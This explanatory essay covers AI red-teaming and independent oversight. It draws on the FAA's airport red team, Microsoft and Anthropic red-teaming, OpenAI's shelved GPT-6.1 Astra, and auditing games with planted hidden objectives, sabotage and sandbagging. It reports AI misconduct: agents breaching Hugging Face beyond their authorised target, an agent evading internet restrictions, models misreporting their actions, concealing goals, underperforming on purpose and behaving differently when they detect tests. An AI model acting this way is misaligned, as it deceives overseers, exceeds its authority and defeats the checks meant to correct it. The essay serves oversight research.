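# Internal red-teaming and independent oversight of AI developers

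## What red teams and independent overseers do

A red team is a group that an organisation tells to attack its own systems or plans, to find weaknesses before an adversary or an accident exposes them. AI developers, the companies that train and release AI models, run such teams against their own models. Some have also begun to accept independent oversight, in which the people examining the company do not depend on the managers they examine for their pay, job or right to speak. An overseer may use a red team's methods, but red-teaming helps a company that wants to know its own weaknesses, while independent oversight helps people outside the company learn whether it looked for weaknesses and what it did about those it found.

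The term "red team" comes from war games. During the Cold War, the US military set up "enemy" teams to challenge its own strategies and defences, with red standing for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States, according to a short history by WTOP (2026), a Washington news station. CyberWire, a security news service, repeats an older story in which Prussian officers of the early nineteenth century played a tabletop war game with blue blocks for their own side and red blocks for the enemy. Computer security specialists adopted the idea in the 1960s and 1970s as penetration testing, in which they try to break into a client's machines with the client's permission, and the practice later spread to AI.

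### The aviation red team

A red team has no power of its own to repair what it breaks into. One American team spent a decade finding that out.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, set up a red team in 1990 in response to the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. The team had four to eight members at any time. They travelled to airports at home and abroad, hid dummy bombs in luggage and tried to get them past the screeners, who worked for the airlines or their contractors. The FAA's local field offices also ran tests, but their rules were meant to be fair to the airlines, so inspectors had to put the dummy bomb in an uncluttered bag, positioned so that the X-ray operator could easily see it. The red team instead hid its dummy bombs in cluttered bags, as a terrorist might.

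The best-documented test took place at Frankfurt in 1996. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), the federal agency that handles whistleblower disclosures, reported the figures in a letter to the President. The team had planned 60 attempts to get a device through the X-ray screening of checked baggage, and screeners missed it in each of the first 13. The FAA suspended the test to give the US airlines a chance to improve. When it resumed the test a few months later, screeners missed another 18, and the FAA's head of security ended the project. *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic* (Dzakovic, 2003), testimony by a leader of the red team to the national commission on the September 2001 attacks, gives the same total of 31 devices missed out of 31 at a major European airport.

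His other figures are less certain. He told the commission that the team breached security "up to 90% of the time", and that its 1998 tests found a detection rate of about 10% at some airports where a field office had reported 90%. The official inquiry published no overall rate to compare with these figures, but other evidence at least points in the same direction. Two weeks after the attacks, Dillingham testified to the Senate for Congress's audit office (*Vulnerabilities in, and Alternatives for, Preboard Screening Security Operations*) that screeners missed 13% of test objects in the FAA's routine tests in 1978 and 20% in 1987. Detection kept declining through the 1990s and fell further as the tests grew more realistic.

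Dzakovic prompted the inquiry by filing a whistleblower disclosure about a month after the attacks. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002) investigated and confirmed that the red team had found high failure rates throughout its existence. After the FAA stood the team down, the inspectors took over covert testing and found an alarming number of failures themselves.

 

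The FAA followed up poorly on the red team's findings. The red team sent headquarters a written report after every trip. Headquarters passed summaries to the field offices, wrote letters of correction to airlines and imposed some fines. But it typically did not show those letters, or the airlines' replies, to the field offices that had to check the repairs. It also did not track whether anyone had fixed the faults or tell the red team what it had done. After Frankfurt, the FAA's regional manager had the airlines' screeners trained on X-ray images of the bags they had missed, and took the results to the German transport ministry. Dzakovic nevertheless testified in 2003 that nobody had acted.

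The FAA could punish an airline only by using tests that followed standard criteria known to the screening companies. The red team's tests were valuable because they went beyond those criteria and were more realistic, so the FAA held that it could not use them in enforcement proceedings. The inspectors also mention fines, which seems slightly inconsistent with the FAA's position.

Dzakovic alleged that managers suppressed bad results to protect the airlines, told the red team not to return to airports that had failed, and from August 1999 ordered it to warn FAA field staff before some tests. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found no evidence of suppression. Records showed return visits to several airports, and failure rates rose slightly after the advance warnings began. Dzakovic replied that the return visits tested different things, a point the inspectors had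 not pursued, and that the inspectors had left out many of his witnesses. The inspectors described "programmatic weaknesses", but the U.S. Office of Special Counsel called the programme "grossly mismanaged" and a danger to the public. It thought the result was the same whether managers had suppressed the findings or neglected them. It also objected that the department had not named any manager as responsible. The new Transportation Security Administration had instead kept the former red team members out of its covert testing unit.

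Better follow-up might not have prevented the attacks. The 9/11 Commission's *Adaptation*, the section of its final report on the FAA, describes every layer of security relevant to hijacking as "seriously flawed". But the airlines' checkpoint guide expressly permitted knives with blades under four inches, so these would have been allowed on board even if screeners had found every bomb in a suitcase. The hijackers also reportedly had instructions to carry items that checkpoints would not detect.

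### What there is to examine

An examiner can assess an AI developer's model, the safeguards around it, or the company's conduct, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

The model is the trained system, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Testers want to know what it can do, such as whether it could help someone break into a network, and what it tends to do when left to work alone. Developers save copies of a model, known as checkpoints, during training. Test results for one checkpoint may not hold for a later one, including the one customers get. Many models also write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text can help an examiner work out why a model did something, but it may not be a complete or faithful record, and outsiders often cannot read the raw version.

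Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to prevent a model from causing harm, such as filters that block dangerous requests, monitors that flag suspicious actions, and limits on which computers the model can reach. A tester whose request is refused while the filters are on learns something about the filters but little about what the model could do without them. It therefore matters whether a test was meant to measure the safeguards or the model's underlying capabilities.

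Overseers who examine a company's conduct check whether its staff ran the tests they announced, whether they protect the weights from theft, who can stop a release, and whether anyone has ever done so. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should examine the organisation as a whole, because risk arises from software, computing hardware and governance together. Someone who tests a single component well can still draw the wrong conclusion about the company.

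What an examiner can learn depends on their access. With black-box access, they can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, much as a customer does. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's weights and the numbers it computes as it runs. An examiner needs documents, records and conversations with staff to assess the company's conduct, which even full white-box access doesn't show.

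### Who does the examining

The in-house red team is closest to the systems and can usually start earliest. In *Red Team*, a review of Micah Zenko's book on the practice, Begley (2016) gives the book's central theme as "you cannot grade your own homework". An in-house team fits that maxim awkwardly because it is hired by the company whose failures it reports.

Internal auditors are also paid by the company, but they report to the board of directors rather than to the managers whose risk management they check. A board committee can play a similar role. Both are limited by how willing the directors are to press concerns with the chief executive.

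Private outside evaluators are separate organisations that test a developer's models or practices. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, is one of the best known. Its founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop such tests. She also told TIME that, as one of the company's more openly critical employees, she expected to be more effective outside it. In its early work, METR used its access to test whether a model could copy itself and operate without human help. Staff gave the model every advantage they could, including the best prompts they could find, suitable tools and extra training. If it still came nowhere near success, they could be fairly confident that the released version would fail too.

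A government body, such as the UK AI Security Institute, does not depend on a developer's fees. Its power to demand access depends on the law it works under, and some government testers rely on the developer's consent. They examine companies, which makes their work different from surveillance of the public. A publicly funded body can also have more than one purpose. Congress, for example, once told the FAA both to regulate civil aviation and to promote it.

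Any of these may carry out tests. An audit is narrower. It checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard and ends in a conclusion that others can rely on.

### Why AI developers are a hard case

Outsiders know far less than the developer does. Brundage and colleagues point out that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. These often don't show under what conditions a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Publishing everything would not solve this problem, because some details would help thieves or attackers and many need an expert to interpret them.

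Developers also compete on speed. A rival may release first during a month of further testing, so the people who ask for the delay have to argue that an uncertain danger justifies a visible setback. Airlines had similar incentives. The Transportation Department's Inspector General told the 9/11 Commission that carriers exerted great pressure to control security costs and limit the effect on their operations. AI systems also keep changing, a problem that airport security had in milder form. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

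An AI model can cause harm before any customer uses it, because developers put their own models, often unreleased ones, to work on their own code and research. A check that happens only at release comes too late for this use, which is called internal deployment. Tests carry risks too. The agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an OpenAI evaluation.

### Five questions

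Arrangements between developers and their overseers vary widely, and most are called "independent." Five questions help to tell them apart. For the FAA's red team, the answers are mostly discouraging.

1. Who chooses what is examined? The FAA had no written criteria for picking airports. By the inspectors' account, headquarters sent the team to Frankfurt expecting poor results, because it wanted figures that would persuade Congress to fund better detectors. At an AI company the choice might be which checkpoint to test, or whether internal deployment counts at all.

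2. What can the overseer see? The red team could pack its bags as it liked, but abroad it needed the host government's approval, and a number of countries refused. Brundage and colleagues sort AI audits into four levels, by how much the auditor must take on the company's word. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

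3. Who pays? The FAA employed its red team. An outside evaluator may depend on fees from the company it examines, and a company that can choose its auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial ties, and an urgent search for other ways to pay.

4. Who controls publication? The red team reported to headquarters, and the public learned the details largely because Dzakovic complained. AI developers usually grant deeper access under private contracts, and can strongly influence when an assessment happens and what appears afterwards. Some hold a redaction right, which lets them remove specified information from an evaluator's report before publication.

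5. Who must act on a finding? At the FAA, airlines received letters, field offices received summaries, and nobody at headquarters followed a fault through to its repair. The Transportation Security Administration later promised a system to track each recommendation, with a follow-up whenever the officials responsible failed to answer in time.

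## How a company's own red team tests its systems

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, building on security red teams it already had. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team works. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Some products were bare models that customers reach over the internet, and others were complete applications containing a model, such as an assistant that summarises a user's email.

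Microsoft's red team only looks for risks, and the staff who build each product are responsible for fixing them. As at the FAA, a lot therefore depends on what happens after the red team reports a finding.

### An operation from start to finish

The team first chooses a harm, such as a customer losing money to a scam, and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this produces more useful findings than starting from a list of attacks. The choice of harm depends on the model's abilities and its intended use. A small model that knows little about chemical weapons may not need a test for that risk. A model can do far more damage when summarising patient records than when helping someone write fiction.

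The team also decides whom to imitate, which may be a criminal or a customer who means no harm. To look for gender bias in an image generator, for example, the team wrote prompts about people in everyday scenes, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without giving anyone's gender. It ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful output is probably worse when an innocent user comes across it by accident than when an attacker works to extract it, though most safety research assumes an attacker.

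Next the team attacks the product as a whole. In one operation it examined an application that used AI to process video, and found that an outdated piece of video software would let an attacker reach the service's internal resources. The weakness was outside the AI model, so testing only the model would have missed it. The product's developers updated the software and moved it to an isolated environment. Another operation found a fault in a model that accepts both text and images. The model usually refused text requests for illegal content but was much easier to mislead through its image input. Neither finding required advanced mathematics. The team has found that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones that need full access to a model's weights, and real attackers tend to prefer the simple ones.

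The team built a tool called PyRIT, which Microsoft has released publicly, to generate many variations of a prompt, send them to a model and score the replies. Many attempts are needed because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single reply gives little idea of how often it will fail. The AI models that PyRIT uses for scoring can recognise hate speech well enough, but they are less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, so the team asks specialists to judge those answers. Some operations depend on human judgement throughout. In one, team members held long conversations with a chatbot while posing as people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who talked of self-harm. Microsoft is still working out with psychologists, sociologists and medical experts what a good reply would be.

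The team writes up each finding under the same headings: the system, the person imitated, the methods (including the steps needed to repeat the attack), the weakness that let them work, and the resulting harm. This format suits ordinary security flaws, which usually behave the same way each time. Harmful text is harder to record. The team may have one prompt that produced one bad answer, without knowing why the prompt produced it, how often it would do so again, or whether another reviewer would call the answer harmful.

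After the developers make a fix, the red team attacks again. Microsoft went through several such rounds to make its Phi-3 language models safer. A fix can introduce a new weakness, so repeating the original attack isn't enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect this cycle to ever produce a perfectly secure product. They want a successful attack to take more resources than it is worth to the attacker, and in early 2025 they thought most models could still be broken with few resources.

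Microsoft's published accounts of its red team give no figures for how many weaknesses the team has found or how many the developers repaired, and they don't say whether a finding ever delayed a launch. Microsoft employs the team and decides what it publishes. Outsiders can therefore learn the team's method but have little way to check how managers respond to the results.

### Anthropic's crowd workers

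An earlier experiment shows how much the results depend on who the attackers are. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, which later released the Claude models, recruited 324 people in the United States as a red team. Most came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Anthropic asked them to make an AI assistant "behave badly" and let them decide how.

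The workers did not know which of twelve models they were attacking. Anthropic had prepared three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion weights, and four versions of each:

- a plain language model with almost no safety measures
- a model whose prompt contained examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation
- a model that wrote 16 replies and showed only the least harmful
- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for the kind of reply that people prefer

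At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic used these choices to train a separate model that scored replies for harmlessness. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

The workers made 38,961 attacks and rated about 35% of them successful. On the harmlessness score, larger RLHF models were harder to attack, while size made little difference to the others. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version. The models that filtered their own replies were the hardest to attack, often because they gave evasive replies. The most telling result may be that the example conversations gave no significant protection against people who could change their approach from one message to the next. In Anthropic's earlier tests, which used a fixed set of prompts, the example conversations had made models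 noticeably less toxic.

The study also had problems that a larger crowd would not necessarily solve. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Some reused a template and changed only a word or two, which made sense for people paid by the task. When Anthropic asked reviewers to judge a sample of 1,000 conversations, they often disagreed about whether an attack had worked, with an agreement score of 0.32, where 1 is perfect. Nobody tried to get harmful computer code out of the models, although Anthropic had trained them partly on code. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found successful types of attack that were missing from the workers' data.

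### From crowds to standing tests

By the time of Anthropic's experiment, developers were already using specialists and AI models as attackers too. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compares six public cases of red-teaming, including Anthropic's experiment. Crowd workers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two of the cases involved six or seven months of red-teaming before release. Anthropic brought in national security experts to test Claude 2. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used language models to attack its Gopher model. This method is far faster than hiring people, but it tends to find only the kinds of offensive reply that the automated scorer has learned to recognise.

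OpenAI's recent system cards, which report how it tested its models, cover much more than offensive language. Its card of 7 October 2026, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, has sections on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules, and on prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model will read. In the mental health tests, software simulates a difficult user. Other sections cover conduct, including whether a model obeys restrictions, heeds warnings and tells users the truth about its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, also covers what the models could contribute to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the development of better AI, and has a section on how OpenAI deploys them internally.

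Many of these are standing tests, which OpenAI can repeat on one model after another. Bullwinkel and colleagues would call at least some of them safety benchmarking, which they distinguish from red-teaming. A benchmark makes models easy to compare, but only on harms that somebody has already thought of. A red team can look for new harms, and its discoveries can lead to new benchmarks, as can incidents. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its new flagship model, reports that the model did so in 0% of cases. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases when tested without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers.

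### What "no failure found" means

A result of 0% can mean very different things depending on the number of trials. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time, and testers run *n* independent trials. The chance that all of them come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a clean run would be a surprising piece of luck. The usual convention is to rule out any failure rate that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate still allowed solves

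(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 failures over 10 million uses. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. To bring the upper limit down to 30 failures in 10 million uses, a developer would need a million trials without a failure.

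Even this limit depends on generous assumptions. The trials have to be independent, and a tester may learn little more from a thousand small variations on one template than from a handful of separate attempts. The trials also have to resemble how people will use the product. The scorer has to catch every failure. The model and its safeguards have to stay the same after the test, and the model must not behave better because it detects that it is being tested.

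The calculation assumes that test requests resemble real use, which may not hold when someone is deliberately attacking the model. It treats requests as random draws from a large pool, but an attacker tries something, sees how it fails and adjusts. If one wording in a million always got past a model's safeguards, a thousand random trials would have only about a 0.1% chance of including it, so the model would almost certainly pass. An attacker who found that wording could then use it every time and share it with others. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that handwritten jailbreaks do circulate widely on online forums. A red team's failure rate is also a poor guide to everyday use, because a team trying hard to cause failures will see more of them than ordinary customers do.

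OpenAI's 0% would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3% if it came from 100 trials, and up to 0.03% if it came from 10,000. On 9 September, six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The UK AI Security Institute soon provided evidence for that warning when it found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two tests used different tasks, so both results may be correct, but a reader who had seen only OpenAI's figure would probably have guessed the institute's result wrong.

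A small measured failure rate is in some ways easier to interpret than a rate of zero. Business Today reported in *An AI model that can hack?* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security specialists, stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time in a hacking test that included bait it was not allowed to take. The remaining 0.07% would mean 7,000 failures in 10 million similar tasks.

### The charge of security theatre

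Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University doubt that "red-teaming" is defined precisely enough to justify how much governments and companies rely on it. A US executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". That definition doesn't specify which flaws testers should look for, who should take part, what access they need or what anyone must do with the results. Feffer and colleagues also sorted 104 research papers by the risks and methods they covered, and found no agreed meaning of the term in those either. They argue that presenting such a loosely defined practice as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater", a display that reassures people without making them much safer.

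Their six cases partly support the charge. Testers found harmful behaviour in all six, including some that more systematic tests had missed, but none of the findings led to a decision against release. The developers published examples in only three cases, and often gave too little detail about their fixes to show whether they had worked. Feffer and colleagues suspect a conflict of interest. An internal team may never recommend blocking a release, and outsiders who would recommend it usually have no power to block one.

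The sample is small, however, and Feffer and colleagues drew it from reports and news stories, where a model that a company quietly dropped would probably not have appeared. They also accept that developers may do useful work in private, and they recommend keeping red-teaming as one method among several. To make the practice less vague, they list questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise, including which version of the model the team will attack, what level of risk is acceptable, who will see the report and who is responsible for fixing any problems.

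Practitioners accept part of the criticism. Ganguli and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most organisations have strong reasons not to share what their red teams find, and they published their own data partly to encourage common standards. They also defended some of the looseness in their method. They had kept their instructions open to encourage creativity, and were unsure how open the instructions should be. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote partly in response to doubts about red-teaming. They offer their standard headings as a step towards common reporting, but warn that a framework can be too restrictive, since part of a red team's job is to explore harms that nobody has defined yet.

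This is a reasonable defence of loose methods, but it does little to answer the complaint about disclosure. Microsoft chose the five case studies in its paper, so readers can learn little from them about whether the company usually acts on its red team's findings. OpenAI's long system cards give outsiders more information, though their length can be misleading. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the November card, Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that much of the card's content has to be there "in case something goes wrong" but looks exactly as one would expect.

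### Can an in-house team stop a release?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not met its safety and alignment standards in internal tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said on the record that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done. The decision and these broad reasons are therefore well established.

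The details come mainly from the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, and from outlets that repeated its account. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had planned an October launch, and that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report its actions accurately. Jain told the newspaper that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal noted in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the newspaper's report did not identify the evaluations. Without their names or scores, outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI would have released an earlier model with the same results.

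Part of the problem seems to have come from an improvement. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, GPT-6.1 Astra was less inclined to give up before finishing a task, but it was also more willing to carry on without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to get a model to push through obstacles while keeping it within its limits. In a test of task completion, the same persistence might have counted as progress.

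This case is easily confused with another from the same month, in which an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September. OpenAI then paused training and other work involving tools for its most capable models. OpenAI said the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mint.

The shelving is a counterexample to the pattern that Feffer and colleagues found in 2024, because the company gave up a launch reportedly planned for the following month after internal tests produced a bad result. It is weaker evidence that the testers could have forced the decision. Mint credits the findings to OpenAI's safety team, but the public accounts do not show who had the final say or whether anyone senior argued for going ahead. OpenAI's managers also had their own reasons to be careful, since the Hugging Face break-in was only two months old and chief executive Sam Altman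 had just joined calls for slower AI development. A launch that senior managers wanted and safety staff opposed would be a harder test, and much would depend on whether the staff could take their case to the board.

A company that shelves a release may still use the model internally. OpenAI planned to investigate why GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse and to keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends. It also continued with the 6.1 series, publishing an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October.

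OpenAI released the next Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects. It is unclear whether it is a corrected version of the shelved model or a separate one. Its system card includes a test called "Blocker Deception", which appears to measure whether a model is honest about obstacles that kept it from finishing a task. Such dishonesty is close to one of the faults Jain described in GPT-6.1 Astra.

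## A blind audit of a model with a planted flaw

When auditors find nothing wrong with a model, the model may be sound or their methods may have been too weak to find the flaw, and their report would look much the same either way. The FAA's red team avoided this problem at airports by hiding a dummy bomb itself, so it knew that screeners had missed the bomb if they let the bag through. AI researchers can test auditors in a similar way, with what they call an auditing game. They train a known flaw into a model, give the model to auditors without telling them what the flaw is, and see whether they find it.

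The best-known example comes from Anthropic. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published it in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

### How Anthropic planted the flaw

The flaw involved reward models. Developers who use RLHF can't ask people to judge every reply, so they train a second model, the reward model, to predict which replies people would prefer. Its predictions can be wrong in consistent ways. If it gives undeservedly high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, for example, a model trained on those scores may start adding chocolate where it doesn't belong. Anthropic set out to build a model that sought high scores from reward models as a goal in itself and concealed this when asked.

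*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the original training and a later imitation of it that produced a public copy of the model. Anthropic first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to replies with film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. It then trained the model on replies that exploited these biases, and used reinforcement learning to strengthen the habit and to teach the model not to reveal its objective. The model also exploited a few biases that Anthropic had left out of this later training, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of scoring well with reward models.

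Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Anthropic had trained it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not.

### How the teams found it

The successful teams searched the training data, attacked the model with prompts and looked at its internal activity. Semantic search finds passages by meaning, so an auditor who notices many odd film recommendations can look for training documents on that subject, even if they use different words. In this game, such a search could find the invented descriptions of the biases.

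Some of the prompts asked the model to write in a role other than the assistant's. A model that has learned to conceal something when writing as the assistant may be more likely to reveal it when writing the user's next message. Marks and colleagues found that having the model write the user's next message revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, while having it continue a third-person description of the assistant's strange behaviour did so in 11.4%. Even the lower rate could be useful to an auditor with time to read a few hundred samples. But when Sheshadri and colleagues tried both methods on their copy of the model, the rates were close to zero, so success may depend heavily on details of the training.

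The third technique uses a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of "features". Ideally, each feature is active only when the model is processing one recognisable thing, such as chemistry or legal language. An auditor can check which features are active when the model behaves strangely, then work out what they represent by looking at other texts that activate them. In the public copy, one feature was active both when the model exploited a bias and when it processed the documents describing the biases. In the original, unaltered model, however, the same feature responded mostly to chemistry and technology. Sheshadri and colleagues were unsure whether this clue would have led an audit team to the answer.

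### What the fourth team's failure shows

The result is some evidence that auditors need a model's weights, but it comes from only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway because it was less skilled or less lucky, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access.

The three winning teams also had both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from their success which mattered more. The training data may have been unusually helpful because it contained documents that described the flaw in plain language. A flaw that emerged by accident might leave no such documents. The safest conclusion is that one team without deeper access failed to find one well-concealed flaw. Another team might have found it without that access, and a different flaw might have been obvious to every team.

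Anthropic also chose the flaw, decided what each team could see and published the results. It had built the model for research, so nobody had to decide whether to hold back a product because of what the teams found.

### AI agents as auditors

Human teams can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start each attempt without that knowledge, so researchers can repeat the same audit and change one tool at a time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes an agent that played the March auditing game. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Tools for examining the model's internal activity and searching its training data were key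 to success. This is better evidence for the value of access than the failure of a single human team. But Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

A larger test gave a less clear-cut answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These ranged from obvious ones, such as constant flattery, to ones that appeared only in certain situations, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 audits. After each audit, the agent could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right.

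With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Its best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's weights. The tool had a second AI model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, the same tools slightly lowered the agent's success rate.

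One behaviour shows how an audit can find a flaw without looking inside the model. A model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this in conversation, and looking inside the model didn't help. But when a tool had the model write users' messages, some of these imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

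Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often made poor use of good tools. Some never tried the tool they had, and others followed false leads or misread the right evidence. AuditBench therefore shows that one fairly small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, couldn't do much with access to weights using the tools of early 2026, not that such access is useless. The "black-box" methods also needed more freedom than an ordinary chat window gives, so the results don't justify limiting auditors to the access customers get.

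*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026) describes Anthropic's test of a version of the audit it runs on its own models before release. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor called Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher then had two hours to read transcripts and judge the five models, and he got all five right. Petri's own summaries and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs, even though the test was easy because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. Petri had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but the evidence got lost when it combined thousands of them.

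### The UK's games on deliberate underperformance

Another kind of flaw, called "sandbagging", directly threatens tests for dangerous abilities. A sandbagging model conceals what it can do, for instance by failing a hacking test it could pass. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. The team also gave some of the models harmless oddities, such as switching languages mid-reasoning, to test whether the auditors would raise false alarms.

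The auditors had the weights of all five models and 160 person-hours. In the first phase they could question the models and examine their internal activity, but not train them further. They judged one model out of five correctly. They suspected all three harmless models, and were confident that Cedar, which was sandbagging, was the only one fit for release. One of the harmless models was a small, weak model padded to look larger. The auditors had expected it to be more capable, so they read its ordinary mistakes as deliberate.

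In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They trained a model on a single correct answer from a test and checked whether its score on the whole test jumped. Cedar's did, and the auditors changed their verdict. They also cleared one of the harmless models. But they became less suspicious of the other sandbagging model and ended with only two correct verdicts out of five. The same method would probably have exposed that model too if they had had time to try it on the right test. It also raised some harmless models' scores, so a jump was not proof of sandbagging.

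These auditors had more access than most outside evaluators get, but in the first phase they did worse than chance. A probe, a simple detector trained to read signs of deception from a model's internal activity, had correctly flagged Cedar, but the auditors had no reliable way to interpret its output and didn't trust it enough to act on it. The game was deliberately hard, and Taylor and colleagues note that ten models, including those in an easier practice round, and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate. Sandbagging that arises by accident may also be easier to find than sandbagging a red team has planted.

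### Models that recognise tests

In all of these games, researchers knew the right answer. An evaluator testing a new model doesn't. The model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. This weakens the test, just as advance notice weakens an inspection.

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often the model's chain of thought mentions being tested. This misses cases where the model recognises the test but doesn't write that it has. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, which wrote that it suspected a test in 0.8% of cases, while tools that read its internal activity detected unspoken awareness in 6.5%. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called the rates of evaluation awareness "significant,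 and not always verbalized".

Later models appear to have more evaluation awareness. Anthropic now has an AI investigator examine a model's internal activity during test conversations, and counts the conversations in which awareness of the test seems to have influenced a real choice. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) put the share at 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

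These percentages are hard to compare because researchers measure different things under the same name. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring evaluation awareness in openly available models and found that the results were barely correlated. The percentages also don't show how much better or worse a model behaves when it is aware of being evaluated, and cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of that.

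Experiments that measure how a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behavior disagree about the direction of the effect. Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the chain of thought of o3, an OpenAI model. When they removed its remarks about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. So o3 behaved better when it thought it was in a test, which is what most people would fear.

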